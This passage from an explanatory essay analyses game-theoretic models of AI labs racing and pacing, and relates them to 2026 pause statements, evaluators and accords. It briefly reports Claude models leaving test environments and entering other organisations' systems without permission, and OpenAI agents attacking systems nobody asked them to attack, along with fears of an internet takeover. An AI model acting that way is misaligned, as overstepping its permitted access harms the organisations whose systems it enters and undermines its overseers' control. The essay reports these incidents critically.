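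In one of their examples, companies compete for shares of a market. With one set of values, a company that is level with a frozen rival gains at a rate of 0.8 by advancing. Of this, 0.3 comes from having a more valuable product and 0.5 from taking market share. The hazard at time t is 0.2 × e^(0.4t), which reaches 0.8 when t is about 3.5. Neither company goes beyond this point in any equilibrium:

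1. Suppose Ann has stopped by time 3.5 and Bob is still advancing. Her technology really is frozen now, and the hazard is at least as high as his gain from going on. He stops.
2. Suppose both are still advancing at time 3.5. Ann knows that if she stops, Bob will see it and stop too. If she carries on, she can't do better than she would against a frozen rival, because any further progress by Bob would only hurt her. Since carrying on is not worthwhile even against a frozen rival, she stops.

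In the centipede game, backward induction leads the players to stop early and lose the gains from cooperation. In this race it also leads them to stop, but stopping is the cooperative choice, and a rational rival will respond by stopping too. Ann needs to know only that Bob is rational, no matter how long the race could have lasted. The argument extends to any number of companies, but each added company requires another layer of knowledge.

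It also doesn't matter what Bob concludes about Ann when he sees her stop, because a company that has stopped has no moves left. In the centipede game, by contrast, a surprising pass by Ann could change what Bob expected her to do later.

Competition still carries the technology further than a monopolist would take it. If Bob's company had never got started, Ann would already have most of the market, so she would have less left to win by advancing. With the same numbers, she would stop at about 1.9. Fudenberg and Koh assume here that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from advancing. The last company to stop therefore has at least as much reason to advance as a monopolist, so the race between two companies cannot end before the point where Ann would stop alone. The two companies either stop together at 3.5 or stop at different times before it. They cannot stop together any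 earlier, because each would then prefer to carry on a little longer alone.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that Bob doesn't see Ann stop but learns of it after a random delay. The news is always true, but it doesn't include the date she stopped. It arrives at rate ω, called the detection rate, so the average delay is 1/ω.

In the main example, the hazard is higher from the start than a company's own gain, so both companies would stop at once if detection were immediate. If detection is delayed, whoever stops first falls behind for a time while the danger continues. The table shows what Ann can expect if the average delay is two years (a detection rate of 0.5 per year).

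| What happens | Formula for Ann's payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| Ann stops and Bob never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| Ann stops and Bob stops when he hears | (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β) | 3.24 |
| Bob stops and Ann stops when she hears | (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ − α) | 5.45 |
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |

The third formula adds Ann's profit before Bob hears that she has stopped to her profit afterwards. Until he hears, her profit shrinks and she may lose it to a disaster. News reaches him at rate ω, and from then on her remaining profit is safe and worth 1/r times its annual value. In the fourth row, Ann is the one still advancing during the delay, so her profit grows instead.

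Stopping first pays better than racing forever if

ω > rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

So if the average delay is longer than 15 years, there is an equilibrium in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both are rational and know it. There is also an equilibrium in which both stop at once.

With a shorter delay, every equilibrium in this example ends the race in finite time, but not necessarily at once. Ann would rather hear that Bob has stopped than stop first, since she gets 5.45 instead of 3.24, and Bob has the same preference. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Each developer loses about 6 per cent of the value of a joint stop for every month they both keep racing. Faster detection shrinks the advantage of stopping second, so they have less reason to hold out. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast enough detection, the technology's expected overshoot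 past the frozen-rival point is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. Their proof also applies to rising hazards if the hazard is bounded and a rival's progress always does some minimum amount of harm.

### A rival who may never stop

So far Ann has known that Bob is rational. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each company has some probability of being a "crazy type", which never stops, whatever it learns. The term follows Kreps and Wilson's paper on the chain store. A company's perceived rationality is the probability p that its rival assigns to it being rational. The odds, p/(1 − p), are convenient to work with. For example, a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25.

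If Ann stops and Bob is the type that never stops, she gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 she would have got by racing, so she loses 0.44 by trusting him. Her possible gain from trusting him depends on what a rational Bob would do.

Suppose a rational Bob is waiting for news that she has stopped. If Ann stops first, he will follow when he hears, and she gets 3.24. She should do this instead of racing forever if

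p × 3.24 + (1 − p) × 0.74 > 1.18.

Her possible gain is 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.07, so the odds must be at least 0.44/2.07 = 0.211, which means a probability of at least 17.4 per cent.

Suppose instead that a rational Bob will stop today, and Ann is expected to do the same. If she stops too, she gets 10 when he is rational. Her alternative is to keep racing until she hears that he has really stopped. This would give her 5.45 if he is rational, and would protect her from stopping alone if he isn't. Stopping together is better if

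p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.74 ≥ p × 5.45 + (1 − p) × 1.18.

If Bob is rational, the difference is now 10 − 5.45 = 4.55, so the odds that he is rational need to be only 0.44/4.55 = 0.096, a probability of 8.7 per cent. Ann needs less confidence in Bob here because a rational Bob stops when she does, so she never has to wait for him to notice.

These two thresholds divide the possible levels of perceived rationality into three ranges.

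| Perceived rationality | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| From 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational companies may all stop at once, or nobody may ever stop |
| Above 17.4% | Rational companies may all stop at once, and two rational companies are unlikely to race forever if perceived rationality is well above the threshold |

In the lowest range, Ann does better to wait for news, whatever strategy a rational Bob follows. If she waits, she gains 0.44 if he never stops and loses at most 4.55 if he is rational. Her expected gain is therefore larger than her expected loss when the probability that he is rational is below 8.7 per cent. Bob reasons in the same way, so neither stops without news from the other. Since news can arrive only after somebody has stopped, neither ever stops.

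When perceived rationality is in the middle range, the outcome depends on what Ann and Bob expect of each other. Suppose it is 12 per cent. If Ann expects a rational Bob to stop today, stopping is worth 1.85 to her and waiting for news is worth 1.69. If she expects him to race until he hears from her, stopping first is worth 1.04 and racing is worth 1.18. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, as in an ordinary stag hunt.

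Above 17.4 per cent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because Ann would gain by stopping first. Some chance remains that two rational companies hold out against each other, but it is at most

(0.211 / odds of rationality)².

The fraction in brackets, k, is squared because the limit is on the chance that both developers hold out forever. If a rational Ann would hold out forever with a probability above k, then however long Bob waits, he still thinks it likely enough that she is rational, still racing and ready to follow him. Stopping first is then worthwhile for him, so if he is rational he eventually does it. The same is true with the roles reversed, so both can hold out forever only if each does so with a probability of at most k, and the chance that both do is at most k². This limit is a weak 71 per cent at a perceived rationality of 20 per cent, but it falls to 4.4 per cent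 at 50 per cent and 0.3 per cent at 80 per cent.

The limit applies only when both companies are actually rational. If one is the type that never stops, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob judge each other accurately and perceived rationality is 17.4 per cent. Both are then rational only 3 per cent of the time, so even perfect coordination between rational companies would prevent few disasters. Reaching a threshold matters much more if the companies are usually rational but underestimate each other.

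### Why faster detection can hurt

Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also reduces the loss from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, which weakens the incentive to stop together. In the paper's formulas, the thresholds for stopping first and for stopping together therefore move in opposite directions.

| Average delay | Perceived rationality needed to stop together | Perceived rationality needed to stop first |
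|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.9% | 68% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% |
| None | Not possible | 4.7% |

If perceived rationality is below both figures in a table row, the companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. Suppose each company puts the probability that its rival is rational at 8.3 per cent (odds of 0.09). When detection is slow, rational companies can stop together. Once the detection rate rises above 0.43, an average delay of about 2.3 years, each would rather keep racing and wait for news, so they can no longer stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a detection rate of 1.79, an average delay of about seven months. Better monitoring therefore makes disaster certain between these two rates.

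Once detection is fast enough, rational companies can again stop racing, but now one stops first and the other follows when it detects this. With no delay in detection, a company with any doubt about its rival would not agree to stop at the same moment, because it loses nothing by waiting an instant for proof. One company therefore has to go first, which is worthwhile only if the odds it gives of its rival being rational are at least 0.049, a probability of 4.7 per cent. Below that level, even perfect monitoring cannot stop the race.

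In this example, faster detection does harm only when perceived rationality is between 6.9 and 11.7 per cent, where it removes every equilibrium in which rational companies stop. Below that range, companies can't stop together at any detection rate, so faster detection can't prevent them from doing so. (The lower threshold stays at 6.9 per cent when the average delay is longer than four years, because the main temptation is then to stop slightly late rather than wait indefinitely for proof.) Above the range, as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together becomes impossible.

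*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that companies that discover they are far apart in capabilities may compete less, while companies that discover they are close may cut corners on safety. Publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only if a small lead is very likely to decide who wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, by contrast, the companies always know how advanced a rival will be if it is still racing, but they don't know whether it has stopped.

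### Why doubt has the opposite effect in the tit-for-tat model

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Kreps and colleagues, players without doubts would always defect, so doubt could only improve the outcome. Doubt can only make the outcome worse here, because rational companies that had no doubts and could observe each other perfectly would stop as soon as the danger justified it.

What Bob gains by imitating a type also depends on which type Ann suspects he might be. If he imitates tit-for-tat, Ann cooperates, but if he acts like a company that never stops, she races too, because she would get only 0.74 by stopping alone. A reputation for never stopping therefore hurts them both. It would help Bob, as a reputation for fighting helped the chain store, only if Ann preferred stopping alone to racing against him.

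Reputations also develop differently in the AI race than in the tit-for-tat model, where Bob can maintain Ann's confidence by cooperating every round. In the race, he can cooperate only once, by stopping. If Ann thinks a rational Bob would have stopped by now, every further month without news makes it more likely that he is the type that never will.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ann can go back to defecting as soon as Bob exploits her, but a company that has stopped cannot return to the race when it learns that its rival is still racing. This makes trusting a rival riskier, but it also lets the rival rely on the news that the company has stopped.

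### How much depends on the assumptions

The thresholds of 8.7 and 17.4 per cent look surprisingly low. A company can be over 80 per cent sure that its rival will never stop and still find it worthwhile to stop first. This is because the hazard is so high that racing is worth little, so a company loses little by stopping alone, while a joint stop would be worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the hazard were 0.6 and everything else stayed the same, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the companies would race to ruin in every equilibrium unless perceived rationality was at least 38 per cent. A less dangerous technology therefore requires more confidence in the rival, even though a hazard of 0.6 still means a 45 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

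The model also assumes that both companies know the hazard, though not exactly when disaster would strike. They would face a constant hazard if disaster struck at an unknown level of technology and they agreed on how likely each level was. But they might not agree. Suppose Bob puts the hazard at 0.45, which means a 36 per cent chance of disaster within a year. His gain from advancing is 0.5, so he would continue even if he knew that Ann had stopped. Although he is rational and seriously worried about disaster, he behaves exactly like the type that never stops.

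Perceived rationality must therefore mean the probability that a rival is rational and also thinks the hazard is above 0.5. Common knowledge that both companies are rational would then not be enough to end the race, because Ann would also need to know what Bob believes about the danger. A RAND analysis similarly concludes that incentives will favour faster development until coordination is based on common knowledge of the global risks. However, an optimistic Bob, unlike a truly irrational one, might change his mind if shown good evidence.

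Evidence can also make companies more overoptimistic. When they are uncertain about the hazard, each year without a disaster is some evidence that it is low, so they may become more willing to race while the technology is becoming more dangerous. This effect depends on their uncertainty, because companies that already knew the hazard would learn nothing about it from avoiding a disaster.

In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) finds that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a catastrophe if they know the threshold that would trigger it and have enough to gain by avoiding it. Uncertainty about the threshold typically causes coordination to collapse, while uncertainty about the damage makes no difference. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can coordinate despite an unknown threshold because the chance of crossing it is high enough to outweigh the gain from advancing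 alone. If that chance were lower, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma, where better information about each other would not help.

The model also assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology and disappears when development ends. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the hazard stays at the highest level reached, so stopping only prevents it from rising further. Each company then compares its gain from advancing with the increase in the hazard, not the total hazard. If the hazard were constant, as in the main example, stopping would not improve safety in this version, so neither company would ever want to stop. The cooperative result therefore applies to dangers such as losing control of a system during its development, but not if existing systems remain just as dangerous after everybody stops building new ones.

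Ann and Bob are also identical apart from their possible types, unlike real companies. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a contest between unequal players who each decide once how much to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, and which restrictions are possible depends only on the preferences of the player who cares most about winning. Ann is in a similar position when she is sure that Bob will never stop. Bob needn't be irrational to keep advancing, since he may have more to gain from it than she does.

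How far one developer is ahead of the other can also matter. In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries. When being ahead is very valuable, whether sharing prevents a race depends on how far apart the two are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies start level and have nothing to trade except the decision to stop.

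Doubts about rationality are more damaging when there are more companies, because the danger remains if even one company never stops. Suppose Ann had four rivals, each independently rational or not, and the payoffs stayed the same. Each rival would need about a 54 per cent chance of being rational for there to be an 8.7 per cent chance that all four are.

Whether more competitors also make rational companies more reckless depends on the model. In Polborn's model, competition can be most dangerous with two rivals, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when many players compete. If players care much more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning, their incentive to take a little more risk is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N players. The fraction is 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten.

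Gan finds that each AI lab races harder when there are more labs, assuming that the total hazard at a given level of research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. With more labs, each is responsible for a smaller share of the danger, so it takes less account of the risk its own speed adds. Gan and Polborn disagree because the most reckless player creates all the risk in Polborn's model, while each lab adds part of it in Gan's. Fudenberg and Koh's main model is closer to Polborn's in this respect, although when two companies advance at the same speed, either could still cause the disaster if the other stopped.

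The argument in *Racing to Ruin* depends heavily on the ban on restarting. Fudenberg and Koh justify the ban by arguing that a company that disbands its research teams and infrastructure may find them too expensive to rebuild. But a company could keep its teams and computers and only pause their work. Its rival would then learn little from the pause about what the company would do next month, and would again need to form beliefs about its intentions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets companies pause and resume at any time.

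## AI developers who can slow down and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let Ann and Bob each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so its capability doesn't change during a pause.

The model has a safety threshold, which represents the state of research on controlling AI systems and how well institutions have prepared for them. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither company can influence. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the hazard can grow as capabilities move further ahead of safety. In this version, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up with them, whereas in the main version of *Racing to Ruin* the danger ended as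 soon as both companies had stopped.

Each company's profits again rise with its own progress at rate α and fall with its rival's progress at the smaller rate β, so both gain if they advance together. The companies treat a disaster only as a loss of future profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would find it easier to hold back.

### When pacing pays better than racing

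Racing companies always develop at full speed, while pacing companies develop at speed g, which keeps them level with the safety threshold. Suppose both companies start at the threshold and the hazard is λ everywhere above it. The last column gives the value of future profits, discounted at rate r, as a multiple of current annual profit.

| What both companies do | Growth of profits | Hazard | Value |
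|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | g(α − β) | 0 | 1/[r − g(α − β)] |
| Race | α − β | λ | 1/[r + λ − (α − β)] |

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), that is, when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by developing at speed g instead of 1. They should give it up if the hazard they avoid is at least as large. With g at 0.5, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the hazard must be at least

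(1 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.125.

If the unit of time is a year, that is a 12 per cent chance of disaster in the first year of a race. At a hazard of 0.1, both companies would rather race, although a ten-year race would have a 63 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the growing one does. The effective hazard is higher for patient companies because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of the race.

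### Three ranges of hazard

Slowing down together can be better for both companies even when neither is willing to slow down alone. Suppose Bob will race whatever Ann does. If they are level, she can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because his company will become the more advanced one. If she is slightly ahead, she can keep everyone safe for a while by staying at the threshold until he catches up. During that time she avoids the hazard λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. This is twice what she would give up if they slowed down together, because Bob's slower progress would then make up for half of her loss.

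The two cutoffs, 0.125 and 0.25, divide the possible hazards into three ranges. The table uses one hazard from each range and a discount rate of 0.3.

| Hazard | Disaster in the first year of a race | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.67 | 5.71 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.2 | 18% | 4.00 | 5.71 | Racing or pacing |
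| 0.3 | 26% | 2.86 | 5.71 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

These results cover equilibria in which the companies base their choices only on their current capabilities and the threshold. In the middle range, the companies are in much the same position as the stag hunters. Both prefer pacing, but a company that expects the other to race does better by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a growing hazard in which a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then finds that the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had been willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety.

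The pacing strategy also has a company that is behind develop at full speed until it catches up, so a company that does this is not breaking the arrangement. The leader eventually waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further first.

If the companies are level but already above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless it is too far behind. With a hazard of 0.2, the formulas imply that they will wait up to about 15 months. If safety needed longer, they would race on, because waiting would expose them to the danger for too long while their profits didn't grow. So even companies that follow the pacing strategy can race to disaster if they start too late.

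Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.1. Racing would be safer than before, but the companies would also gain less by it, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is stronger.

Companies can also base their choices on what has happened so far. This lets them sustain pacing with a version of grim, in which both pace until one departs from the plan and then both race forever. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so threats do not lower the first cutoff. The same kind of threat can also support less cautious arrangements. In part of the middle range, both companies can earn more by taking turns at dangerous development than by pacing.

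### What replaces trust in the rival's type

In this model, it is common knowledge that both companies are rational. Neither has to wonder whether the other is a type that never stops, so their restraint depends on their incentives and on what they can observe. If Ann slows down and immediately sees Bob racing, she can speed up again having lost almost nothing. She could not do this in *Racing to Ruin*, so she needed a minimum level of trust before she would stop.

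In the middle range, two companies that know each other to be rational will still race if each expects the other to. To pace instead, they need a reason to expect pacing from each other, such as a public plan, and they need to notice quickly if either departs from it.

### When progress is hidden

AI companies' internal systems are usually more advanced than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a system and deploying it. Until the company deploys the system, rivals cannot see it and it does not affect profits or risk.

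The lag gives Ann an opportunity to cheat. She can race in secret for a time L while Bob paces, which puts her ahead by (1 − g)L. When he finds out he starts racing too, but he never closes the gap. With a hazard of 0.2 and the other values used here, cheating is worth

8 − 4e^(−0.125L),

which starts at 4, the value of an ordinary race, and rises with the lag. It reaches 5.71, the value of pacing, when L is about 4.5 years. With a longer lag, the companies can't sustain pacing. The limit is much tighter when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

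| Hazard | Longest lag at which the companies can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.2 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

Fudenberg and Koh do not combine the lag with doubts about rationality, but their formulas can show how the two would interact. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 and Bob may be a type that always races. Ann can race from the start, or pace until she sees what he has done. If the lag is one month, pacing is the better of the two when she thinks there is at least a 5 per cent chance that he is rational and will pace. If the lag is a year, she must think the chance is at least 39 per cent, because it would take her longer to see that he was racing.

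The assumption that only deployed systems are dangerous is doubtful. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. It also reports that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents during testing. If hidden systems can cause a disaster, a company that races in secret endangers its rival before the rival can respond.

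### Models in which companies choose once

Earlier models of AI races gave developers no opportunity to watch each other and respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models developers who decide once how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of finishing first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) takes a similar approach to companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety.

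If the same total resources are spread over more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. With enough companies, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

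A company in this model can still influence its rivals if it credibly commits in advance to a slower and safer approach, because the others then slow down as well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Ann can instead make her restraint depend on Bob's, and resume if he doesn't cooperate. Real companies can do both to some extent, but only if their rivals can tell whether they are keeping their word.

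### What the statements of 2026 changed

A public statement or voluntary measure can affect a race by changing what companies believe about each other's types, how quickly they detect each other's progress, or what they gain by racing. Hassabis and Amodei expressed conditional support for a pause at Davos in January, but their remarks did little to change any of these. A company that intended to race would also want its rivals to pause, so it could have said the same thing. The remarks may still have made it easier for each company to expect the other to cooperate.

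In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. Such tools would mainly improve detection. The letter was weak evidence about the companies' types, since a company may find it harder to race in secret if many of its staff want to slow down. But the signatories do not necessarily decide how fast their employers go.

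In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the danger had grown. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If rival companies accept this argument, they will expect to lose more by racing, perhaps enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

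The essay also says that Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of more powerful ones, so they could have done little useful work with the extra time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would mean a low value of g. If g were close to zero, pacing would need a hazard of 0.25, instead of 0.125, to be worthwhile.

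Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said development needed to slow down, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Fudenberg and Koh also list Hassabis as a supporter. This agreement among rivals matters most in the middle range, where each company will pace only if it expects the others to.

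### Evaluators inside the companies

Of all these measures, embedded evaluators have the clearest effect on detection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could shorten or eliminate the delay before rivals learn of a company's progress. A company can benefit from letting outsiders watch it, because its rivals then have less to fear from pacing.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The first results showed how difficult it is to share such information with competitors. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping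 other developers go faster.

Rivals therefore learned METR's conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning. In its main conclusion, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Honest monitoring can reveal that a company is speeding up, which would give rivals following a grim strategy a reason to race.

The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September also calls for outside auditors. According to Mascellino, the auditors will check whether a company's safety controls work. This could make development less dangerous, but rivals would not necessarily learn how fast the company is going. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could help them agree on where the safety threshold lies.

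### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also set out principles for legislation, including a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

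A delay is better evidence of a company's type than a speech, because it costs the company money. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With the values in the example above, a company that paused for six weeks while its rival raced would earn about 6 per cent less profit from then on.

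But the delay may have cost Anthropic less than this. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. If investors reward companies for appearing careful, a company that means to race later might also announce a short delay. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors do this, since the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and other news could have moved them.

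Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This slows development directly, though only slightly. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, which suggests he thinks a company could wait much longer if its rivals had to follow the same rule.

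*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Holding back releases can protect the public from unsafe products, but if a company keeps developing models that it does not release, the gap between its internal and public capabilities grows, and rivals can see less of what it is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain. Anthropic's delay to training and its use of evaluators have the opposite effect.

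### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Some critics think the companies have other reasons for wanting a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a different explanation for why companies ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. Common rules reduce the pressure on each company to neglect safety to keep up, so a company may sincerely want rules that it wouldn't follow alone. The critics' charge could still be true, because a rule can make development safer and also keep out newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't show how much a rule would keep out newcomers, since it contains only two companies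 and nobody else can enter. Established companies could even use the finding that fewer competitors make the race safer as a respectable argument for excluding others.

Agreements between competitors can also be illegal. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

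In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the companies gain from slowing down only because it prevents a disaster. If there were no hazard, joint racing would be worth 20 times current annual profit in the example, compared with 5.71 times for pacing. The suspicion behind the lawsuit is still understandable, because a grim strategy can also keep prices high without a written contract when each company expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its prices.

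This depends on the assumption that α is larger than β, so that both companies profit when they advance together. If advancing together mostly intensified competition and reduced their profits, they would want to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe, and customers would have good reason to object. A court therefore cannot use the model to determine which motive the real companies have. Admitting evaluators is less of a problem, because a company can do this without agreeing on a pace with anyone.

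### Whether the pledges bind

The White House accord creates no new legal requirements and imposes no penalty on a company that breaks its promise, though the company may lose its reputation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start".

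Evaluators can help only if their reports are reliable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies it evaluates. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

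In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator's lack of authority matters less than a regulator's would. The evaluator doesn't have to stop a company from racing if it can tell the rivals in time for them to respond. If Anthropic dismissed its evaluators, the dismissal would itself be a warning. Doubts about the evaluators' independence are more serious, because a rival that doesn't believe the reports is in the same position as one that never receives them.

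Legislation could make restraint depend less on promises. ABC News reports that Amodei wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the pacing strategy, with the government enforcing the threshold. A company of any type would then have less to gain by racing, whatever it expected its rivals to do.

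Other critics object to the way Anthropic competes in the meantime. Amodei argues that a safety-conscious company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's own rapid progress also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Both effects can occur together. A rival might copy Anthropic's use of evaluators, which would shorten the detection lag, and still speed up to match its models, which would move capabilities further ahead of safety.

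Pledges by American companies would not cover developers in other countries, even if every American company kept them. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a long slowdown by US companies alone could leave the lead to a Chinese developer that has made no commitment to pace its work.

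## Rival states: reassurance, verification and AI moratoria

A slowdown that also covered Chinese developers would need the consent of both governments, and each would have to judge whether the other really wanted restraint. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mainly in arms races.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines how two states that distrust each other can find out whether their distrust is justified. A trustworthy state prefers to return its rival's cooperation, while an expansionist state prefers to exploit it. Both types are rational, and each state knows only its own type. Trust here is the probability a state assigns to its rival being trustworthy. The payoffs below come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020).

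| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy state cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Trustworthy state defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Expansionist state cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Expansionist state defects** | 2 | 0 |

Two trustworthy states are in a stag hunt, and two expansionist states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann leads a trustworthy state and her trust in Bob's state is t. If a trustworthy Bob would cooperate, she expects 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting. She should therefore cooperate when

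3t − 1 ≥ t, that is, when t ≥ 1/2.

If trust is only 1/3 on both sides, a single deal fails even when both states are trustworthy. Kydd's solution is to start with a smaller issue, whose payoffs are α times those of the main one. Both states decide at the same time whether to make a concession, see what the other did, and then face the main issue. A concession reassures Ann only if an expansionist Bob would not have made it.

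Suppose both sides expect trustworthy states to concede and expansionist states to refuse, and cooperate on the main issue only after both have conceded. The payoffs over both steps are then:

- for a trustworthy state, t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α from conceding and tα from refusing
- for an expansionist state, t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α from conceding and 2tα from refusing.

With trust at 1/3, three sizes of concession give these results:

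| α | Trustworthy state: conceding, refusing | Expansionist state: conceding, refusing | The concession is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.27 | Too small |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | About right |
| 3 | 0.67, 1 | −0.33, 2 | Too large |

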